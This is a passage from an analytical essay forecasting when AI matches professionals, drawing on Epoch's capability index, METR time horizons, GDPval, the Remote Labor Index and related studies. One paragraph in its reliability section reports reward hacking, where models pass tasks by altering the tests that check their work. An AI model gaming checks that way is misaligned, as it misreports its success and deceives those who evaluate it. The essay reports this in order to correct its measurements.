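| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

These values come from the data behind Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was also 15, or 16 to 17 if measured only to GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval is more than six points wide, so a forecaster shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 14 and 16.

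The speed-up in 2024 is likely but not certain. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time. But METR's time horizons also grew faster that year, and the first reasoning models are an obvious possible cause.

If the best model's score rises 14 to 16 points a year from Claude Fable 5's, it would reach between 212 and 219 at the end of 2029, a larger rise than the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. But the scale doesn't mark the level of a top human expert, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images.

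### Why the total matters less than its parts

The wide spread in estimates of effective compute largely cancels out when a forecaster extends the index. Suppose training compute has grown 5x a year while the index rose 14 points a year. If algorithms improved 3x a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute was worth about 12 points. If they improved 60x a year, there were more tenfold increases, each worth less than 6 points. Both rates fit the past data and give the same forecast as long as the trends continue.

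The two cases diverge when compute growth slows. If growth in training compute drops from 5x to 2x a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the index rises by about 9 points a year in the first case and 12 in the second. Fast algorithmic progress therefore partly offsets a slowdown in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone, at constant compute, would provide a little over half of the recent rise in capability.

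But if algorithmic progress itself depends on growing compute, it would not make up for a slowdown in compute growth. If both slowed in proportion, the index would rise by only 6 points a year instead of 9 to 12. Over the six years from the end of 2029 to the end of 2035, that difference adds up to between 20 and 35 points, and the upper figure is nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. For a date in the 2030s, this dependence matters more than whether the historical rate was 3x or 10x.

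### Gains that appear only at scale

The best evidence for such a dependence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade, and found that most made little difference. The main exception was the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

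Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, and credited the Transformer with a 352-fold gain. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, in which developers spend more of their compute on text and less on model size than under an earlier rule. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. Much of the progress in algorithms may therefore have come from two ideas whose benefits grew with compute budgets, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas.

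The measured rate of progress then depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. In a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern variant of the Transformer, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while the advantage over a standard Transformer stays at 2x because the algorithm never changes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the extreme case into a formula:

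capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten. Raising A further achieves nothing until T grows as well. The same appendix offers another reading of the evidence, which is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale precisely because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for other kinds. This is possible, but no experiment has tested how many such algorithms there are to find.

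There are more direct reasons for doubt. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation to about 10²². Gundlach's team acknowledges that an LSTM might scale better with more careful tuning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale and found them negligible, though its historical data make it hard to separate better methods from bigger budgets. Epoch AI adds that models improved during the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't explain. The gains from better algorithms therefore probably do depend on scale, but only in part.

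### Experiments and data

Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model. Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and that the opposite also happens. For example, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. The recent gains without much extra training compute are consistent with this, because companies' total computing power kept growing quickly, which gave them more room for experiments.

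The shortage of text could limit both factors in effective compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, model size and the amount of text grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. If training compute grows 5x a year, the text needed grows about 2.2x a year. A training run in late 2026 could ideally use 400 trillion tokens, already more than Common Crawl holds, and at this growth rate the figure would reach about 4,500 trillion by the end of 2029.

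Better data may also be the main source of the efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. The Epoch AI article calls that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. Following the researcher Beren Millidge, it attributes much of the gain to filtered, purpose-made and synthetic text. However, the measured effects of better data are smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency, although the makers of a newer one claimed 10x.

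The usual response to the shortage of training data is that models can make their own. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage "relatively smoothly" by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world, though they consider it just as possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade. Distillation needs a stronger teacher model, so it can't supply this data at the frontier. Reinforcement learning can, provided that something checks the answers. A computer can test a program or verify a formal proof quickly and cheaply. Checking a legal strategy or a diagnosis takes an expert or a long wait, so self-made data will probably relieve the shortage in software and mathematics well before it does in most other professions.

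## The length of task AI can complete, and where the trend leads

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by the time a skilled person needs for a task, so it corresponds to a particular amount of human work, unlike a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That makes it the most common starting point for forecasting dates, although nearly all the evidence behind it comes from software.

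### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or TH1.1, uses 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets from these tasks to a horizon:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of tasks METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's value.
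2. Each AI receives the same instructions and attempts the tasks on its own, with repeated runs.
3. For each AI, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The curve has the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

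where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, α reflects how able the AI is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, whether the AI needs five minutes or a day. The fit does not use release dates, so the steady growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

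The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because an AI is more reliable on shorter tasks. METR's first results for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. Putting both points into the equation gives a β of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. GPT-5's chance of success would therefore be 64% on a task of just over an hour and 36% on one of four and a half hours. If the curve held that far, its 99% horizon would be half a minute.

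This decline is more gradual than it would be if an AI made fatal mistakes at a constant rate for every hour of human work. In that case, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. For example, GPT-5 fails at some tasks that take people ten minutes and succeeds at others that take them most of a day.

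### From four minutes to a working week

The early values below come from METR's January 2026 release. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the values for o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks.

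| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
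| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

GPT-5's value is higher than the one tdo posted because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

By the spring of 2026, the best models failed few of the tasks in METR's original set. Most of those tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR therefore added a new set, TH2, in an update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 includes more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

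GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal's news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That suggests a task length of roughly 40 hours, though "about a week" is imprecise. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

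METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen since its first report:

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 7x |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 update, TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9) | 10x |

The faster pace is probably real, because the November interval excludes seven months. The interval also includes 89 days, or about 2.9 months, so there is no clear sign of a change since January.

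Results from later in 2026 also favour the faster trends. GPT-6 Astra came out just over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a doubling time of 196 days predicts about 15 hours for Astra, and one of 89 days predicts about 48. The week reported for Astra is much closer to the second. At the start of the year, a METR employee calculated that the old pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making those forecasts, the same employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they were much too conservative.

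### Extending the trend

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

If the present horizon is 40 hours, a working month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take a little over seven months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as the 40-hour horizon, or 5.6 doublings.

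The table's starting date is 20 November 2026. The 80% rows are based on the assumption that the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. That would make the 80% horizon about seven hours today.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
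| One month, 80% success | 4.5 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| One year, 80% success | 8.1 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

METR's own extrapolation, which it calls "naive", reaches 200 hours in July 2027. The formula gives the same date, since going from 40 to 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months. The ends of METR's interval for the doubling time would move that date to April or November 2027, and a return to doubling every seven months would move it to March 2028. The calculation is naive because it assumes that whatever drove recent progress will continue at the same rate.

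The dates depend on the logarithm of the starting horizon, so they are fairly insensitive to its exact value. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the table would be one doubling time later, or 3.6 months on the faster trend. An error in the doubling time affects the dates more because it applies to every doubling still to come.

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial check on the pace. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, according to Naam. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate. However, the five-point figure comes from the same METR measurements, so the check confirms only that progress on other benchmarks has continued. It doesn't show that the link between the index and the horizon will hold for much longer tasks.

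### What length would amount to a job

Using the date when AI can complete one-month tasks as the date when it can do professional work assumes that a month is long enough. There is a reasonable case for this assumption. Professionals rarely work alone for more than a month without showing anyone the result, and managers already divide large projects into smaller pieces. An AI that could complete each piece could do most of the work, with a person or another AI coordinating it.

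The main difficulty is that METR's tasks are self-contained, so a capable stranger can read the instructions and begin. Lee points out that real tasks are often connected, that goals change as people work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A solicitor's letter may take an hour to write but depend on ten years of dealing with the client. The task could therefore be timed at an hour or at years, depending on whether the person writing the letter already has that knowledge.

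The need for reliability also raises the required length. Suppose a year's work consists of twelve month-long projects, each of which depends on the one before. An AI that succeeds at 80% of such projects would complete the year's work only 7% of the time. To complete it 80% of the time, the AI would need to succeed at just over 98% of the projects. If its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does, an AI that reliable on month-long projects would have a 50% horizon of about eleven working years. Starting from 40 hours, the trend reaches that length in August 2029 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in March 2032 if it doubles every seven months.

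This example is probably too pessimistic about failure, because it assumes that nobody notices when a project fails and runs it again. It also relies on the far end of the curve, where a small error in β changes the answer greatly. Still, requiring dependable work can move the date by a year or more, even if the pace of progress stays the same.

Perhaps no finite task length is enough to show that AI can match top professionals. If an AI lacks some ability that a job needs, such as learning from experience over several years, a longer horizon on software tasks won't supply it. METR's November results give some reason for this concern, because its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in one exercise useful. A horizon measured on programming also doesn't automatically apply to medicine or law.

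An AI could do better than professionals at every task length even if its 50% horizon were finite, because people also fail at long tasks. Some of METR's tasks were too hard for everyone who attempted them. For a forecast of top-expert-level AI, the relevant comparison is between the AI's success rate and that of the best people on the same work. METR's horizon doesn't measure this, because it is based on how long successful people took and leaves out how many failed.

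### How reliable the measurements are

The horizon is least certain for long tasks, where forecasters need it most. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current pace. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." TH2's longer tasks should help locate the best models' limits, but their lengths are also estimates, so they are less help in determining how long such work takes people.

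*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the human timings matter. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from only a few people. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

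These results are consistent, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, and the growth between models doesn't change. An error of 2.3x shifts a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months on the faster trend.

The doubling time would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could cause such an error, though the public data can't test this. METR's recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. Its estimates of the newest models' horizons would therefore be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

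METR bases task lengths only on successful human attempts, which also tends to shorten the horizons. If three engineers give up on a task and one finishes it in two hours, the recorded length is two hours, although most engineers would evidently need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The choice of people to time has a larger effect in the opposite direction. METR's times represent a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might finish as much as ten times faster. Someone who already knows a body of code doesn't spend the first day learning it. Measured against such experts, a 40-hour horizon could shrink to four hours. That would add 3.3 doublings to the wait for any target, which is a year at the faster pace and almost two at the slower. This correction matters more for top-expert-level AI than for most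 uses of the chart, because such AI has to match the experts. Companies' records of their own research work also suggest a shorter horizon. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

The mix of tasks also affects the trend. When METR re-evaluated the same models on TH1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones made growth look faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

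Nguyen and Fithian found a related problem with the scale. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are scarcely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

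This casts some doubt on how impressive the progress of 2023 and 2024 was, because most of the climb from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 40 minutes fell within the flat stretch. The flat stretch doesn't explain the fast pace since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, at one hour. Going from there to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours took 5.3 doublings in a little over 18 months, or about 3.4 months per doubling.

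Cheating is harder to correct for. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by altering the test that checks its program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR rewrote or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to cheat on. Suppose an AI passes half the tasks of a certain length, but a fifth of those passes are cheats. Counting the cheats as failures lowers its success rate from 50% to 40%. If the odds of success fell by the same proportion at every task length, GPT-5's curve implies a horizon about 40% shorter. But counting every cheat as a failure could be too harsh, since the model might have succeeded honestly without the shortcut.

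Most of these problems affect the estimated length of the horizon more than its growth rate. There is fairly strong evidence that the horizon doubles around every four months on software tasks with checkable answers, but weak evidence that it now equals 40 hours of an expert's ordinary work.

### Whether the doublings will get shorter

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. There are two main arguments for expecting it to shrink instead, which would make growth superexponential. The first is that long tasks may differ from one another less than short ones do, so an AI that can plan, recover from mistakes and keep track of a project for a month may need few new skills to continue for two. The second is that if an AI eventually matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon relative to theirs will have no upper limit, whereas a horizon that doubles at a constant rate is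 always finite.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. It shows that the trend must bend upwards at some point if AI is to match people at tasks of every length, but not when it would bend or whether AI will get that far.

The fall in the doubling time from seven months to under four could reflect either superexponential growth or a single jump in the growth rate in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. If growth is superexponential, the doubling time should keep shrinking, whereas after a single jump it should settle at its new value. The November estimate of 3.6 months is no shorter than January's 89 days (about 2.9 months), which favours the single jump, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gradual acceleration.

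Later results have directly tested one superexponential forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included a curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, a commenter under tdo's post called it strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only some months too early. But the curve then rose to tasks lasting months by late 2026, whereas an 80% horizon based on the reported working week would be about seven hours. That gap is too large to blame on noise, and it counts against this curve more than against a gentler one.

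*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because of the rising cost of scaling up reinforcement learning, much the same reason Ord gives. Growth had not slowed by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 10x a year.

How much these possibilities matter depends on how distant the target is. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling could then take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

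| Each doubling, compared with the last | One working year, 50% success | One hundred working years, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | March 2028 | January 2029 |
| The same | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 10% longer | January 2029 | July 2033 |

The three assumptions give dates that differ by only ten months for a one-year horizon, but by four and a half years for a hundred-year horizon. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the last, the total time for any number of them can't exceed 36 months, so the horizon passes every finite length before the end of November 2029. Whether a job corresponds to one year or a hundred therefore hardly affects the forecast if doublings keep shortening, but it matters much more if they lengthen.

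Slower growth in computing power could lengthen the doubling time of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, a fall in compute growth from 5x to 2x a year would stretch a doubling time of 3.6 months to more than eight. If that happened only at the end of the decade, the horizon on the current trend would already have passed a working year at 80% success, and the slowdown would delay only forecasts that require much longer tasks or much greater reliability.

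## Tests on paid professional work

METR's tasks nearly all involve software, and a program marks the results. Since 2025 several groups have instead given AI the work of accountants, lawyers, architects and designers, and asked people to judge the results. These tests come closer to measuring whether AI can match top professionals, but their results differ widely. In October 2025 the best AI matched or beat a professional's work almost half the time on one test and one time in forty on another.

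### GDPval: an AI's work beside an expert's

The more favourable result came from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that make up more than 5% of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the finished product that a professional made in response. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and the longest take several weeks.

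For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and the human. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and each model had nine comparisons per task. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly up to GPT-5. The 47.6% figure is from autumn 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then, so it probably understates what AI can do in late 2026.

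An AI exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50%, because two equally good workers each win half the contests that don't end in a tie. Scores well above that are harder to interpret, because two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. If grading were a two-way choice and every grader had the same independent chance of picking the better work, that agreement rate would put the chance at 82%, so an AI that always did better work would score only 82%. The real maximum score is probably higher, since experts are likely to disagree most when two pieces of work are close in quality. Still, GDPval is better for detecting when AI matches experts than for measuring how far it surpasses them.

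The score also leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. Each request contains everything the AI needs to know, whereas professionals often spend a good part of a job working out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the AI did worse. The AI also delivers its work once, without asking questions first or revising it. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations between people.

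A count of wins and ties also gives every loss the same weight. An AI might match or beat an accountant on 97 reports out of 100 but invent a large debt in one of the other three. GDPval would count that report as one loss, the same as a report that lost for ugly formatting, even though the client might lose a business over the invented debt. An AI could therefore outperform the experts on this test and still be too dangerous to use without supervision.

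Part of the gap between AI and experts in 2025, however, came from careless mistakes that developers could correct without a more capable model. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its work, including by looking at images of the finished pages, eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

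### A projection from thousands of ordinary tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations and doesn't come with a date. A much broader study from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. They proceeded in four steps:

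1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 (63%) on which it judged that AI could save at least a tenth of the time.
2. GPT-5 turned each task into concrete examples of about 150 words, containing all the information needed for a written answer.
3. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025.
4. Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9, according to what a manager would think of them. Nobody told them that the answers came from AI.

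By July 2026 this had produced 60,845 usable ratings on 6,648 tasks. The workers also estimated how long each example would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours.

A rating of 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient" without edits, 8 means average quality and 9 means superior quality. At the median length, the fitted curves put about 60% of answers at 7 or above, 49% at 8 or above and 26% at 9. These figures average over all 41 models, including weak and old ones.

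To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues looked only at the leading models of each period and fitted this equation for the chance *p* of a minimally sufficient answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 + 0.411 × R − 0.308 × log₁₀(T)

*R* is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and *T* is the length of the task in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, as in METR's equation. Each additional year in *R* adds 0.411 to it, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

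The last term is surprisingly small. Doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only about 9%, compared with more than 40% for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The study's title refers to this difference. If success falls steeply with length, progress is like a wave that crashes over tasks of one length after another, and workers get little warning. If it falls gently, AI improves on tasks of all lengths at once, like a rising tide. A gentle slope also means that task length has little effect on the forecast date. A job ten times as long reaches the same success rate only nine months later, while going from 80% to 95% success takes almost four years.

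Mertens and colleagues project that by 2029 AI will succeed on most of these tasks 80% to 95% of the time at the minimally sufficient standard. They expect AI to take several more years to reach the same rates at superior quality. The table shows the calculation for a task of median length. The figures for the two higher standards are based on the gap between the curves for all models and on the assumption that the odds grow at the same speed, as they roughly did between the models from before 2025 and the later ones. The last two columns are based on the assumption that progress slows to half speed after the end of 2026.

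| Quality of the answer | 80% success | 90% success | 95% success | 80%, half speed | 90%, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | end of 2026 | end of 2028 | late 2030 | end of 2026 | late 2030 |
| At least average | early 2028 | early 2030 | late 2031 | early 2029 | early 2033 |
| Superior | mid-2030 | mid-2032 | spring 2034 | early 2034 | early 2038 |

The date near 2029 therefore applies to work that a manager would only just accept. Requiring superior work adds about three and a half years at any given success rate. If the pace of progress also halves, AI reaches a 90% success rate on superior work in 2038.

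Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound on the speed of progress, because it assumes that the recent pace continues despite the rising cost of compute. They also warn that the far end of the curve is uncertain, because nearly all the observed success rates lie between 40% and 70%. Another curve could fit those rates equally well but approach 100% much earlier or much later.

The tasks are also easier than the jobs they come from. A tenth of them supposedly take a person 25 hours or more, yet the AI needed to write only 700 words. An engineer who spends a week on a design hands over much more than that, so the workers may have been rating a plausible summary of the work. This could explain why the time a task takes mattered so little. The researchers also tested whether workers had misjudged how long tasks take. To flatten METR's slope to theirs, the typical estimate would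 have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. But that test doesn't rule out that the estimates are right and the answers contain only part of the job.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length at which AI succeeds half the time doubled every 3.8 months. This is close to METR's 3.6 months but isn't strong support for METR's trend, because the success curve is nearly flat. A tiny improvement in success therefore greatly increases the task length at the 50% point, which makes the doubling time look short and very sensitive to the exact slope. The equation above gives about 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate, which rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

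### Whole projects

AI does far worse on complete commissions. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of finished work from freelancers and collected others from the web. Their test has 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. The mean was 29 hours, four times the mean in GDPval, and the average cost was $633.

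Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, so the result is much less noisy than GDPval's.

At launch, the best AI scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.2%. Import AI (2026) reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%. The Decoder also gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the announcement by the test's co-creator, the Center for AI Safety, gives 15.8%. The three models also ran with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, which may explain some of the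 improvement.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both published in October 2025, test whether AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. One likely reason for the gap is that the Remote Labor Index uses longer projects, which have more places to go wrong, and one serious flaw can make a whole project unacceptable. The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The Remote Labor Index includes much more design, video and sound work, which AI handles less well than text.

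The Remote Labor Index is therefore a poor guide to when AI will match a tax adviser, but a useful warning for any forecast that covers "virtually all" cognitive work. It is easier than real freelancing in some ways, because it leaves out projects that require talking to the client and work, such as search engine optimisation, whose results take time to judge.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is meant to cover more of the economy. More than 250 industry experts helped build over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, all with results that can be checked. AI fully completed less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier, averaged over the usual combinations of model and scaffolding.

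Results for all three tiers combined were better. In the June 2026 ranking reported in The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 passed 22%. Their mean scores were much higher, at 43% and 41%. If the mean gives credit for partial success, AI often completed much of a job without finishing it, which is little use to an employer who wants to hand over the whole job.

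This test checks whether the AI meets a fixed requirement, rather than comparing its work with a person's as GDPval does, so a pass rate of 50% wouldn't mean that it had matched professionals. If most professionals would also fail the hardest tasks, AI could match them with a low score.

### Putting people on the AI scale

The tests so far compare AI with particular pieces of human work. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* instead places people on the same scale as AI models, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Lab collected people's scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group of people into the calculation as if it were another model. The results are in the method's original units, not on the index's more familiar scale, which has scores such as 130 or 150.

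| Group or model | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

AI passed domain experts on this measure in 2025. The Lab then drew a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date. The line reaches the top performer's score in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

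The top performer's level in that estimate comes from just two scores, neither of them for professional work, so the estimate is only indirect evidence of when AI will match top professionals. One is a leading player's score on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. The other is the 90% that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored on MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. A third score could change the level a lot, so the ten-month interval is much too narrow.

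The Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because ordinary people do well on them and AI traditionally hasn't. With those eight included, the average human scored above the domain experts, which makes no sense. A single scale can't describe both humans and AI when they find different things difficult. But removing the tests that favour people probably makes the October 2027 estimate too early for AI that has to be good at virtually everything.

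One reader objected that AI clearly hasn't overtaken experts, since employers still pay them. The Lab replied that experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than the leading models. Both points are correct. The comparison holds for closed questions with known answers, and the Lab warns that matching an expert on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace the expert.

### Average, expert and top professional

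AI has probably already reached the standard of an average worker on short written tasks with complete instructions. The MIT equation and the gap between its quality levels imply that leading models have produced answers of at least average quality more than half the time since about September 2024. One would expect about the same from an average worker, but the study can't confirm this because all the answers came from AI. On the same trend, models would not reach at least average quality nine times out of ten until early 2030.

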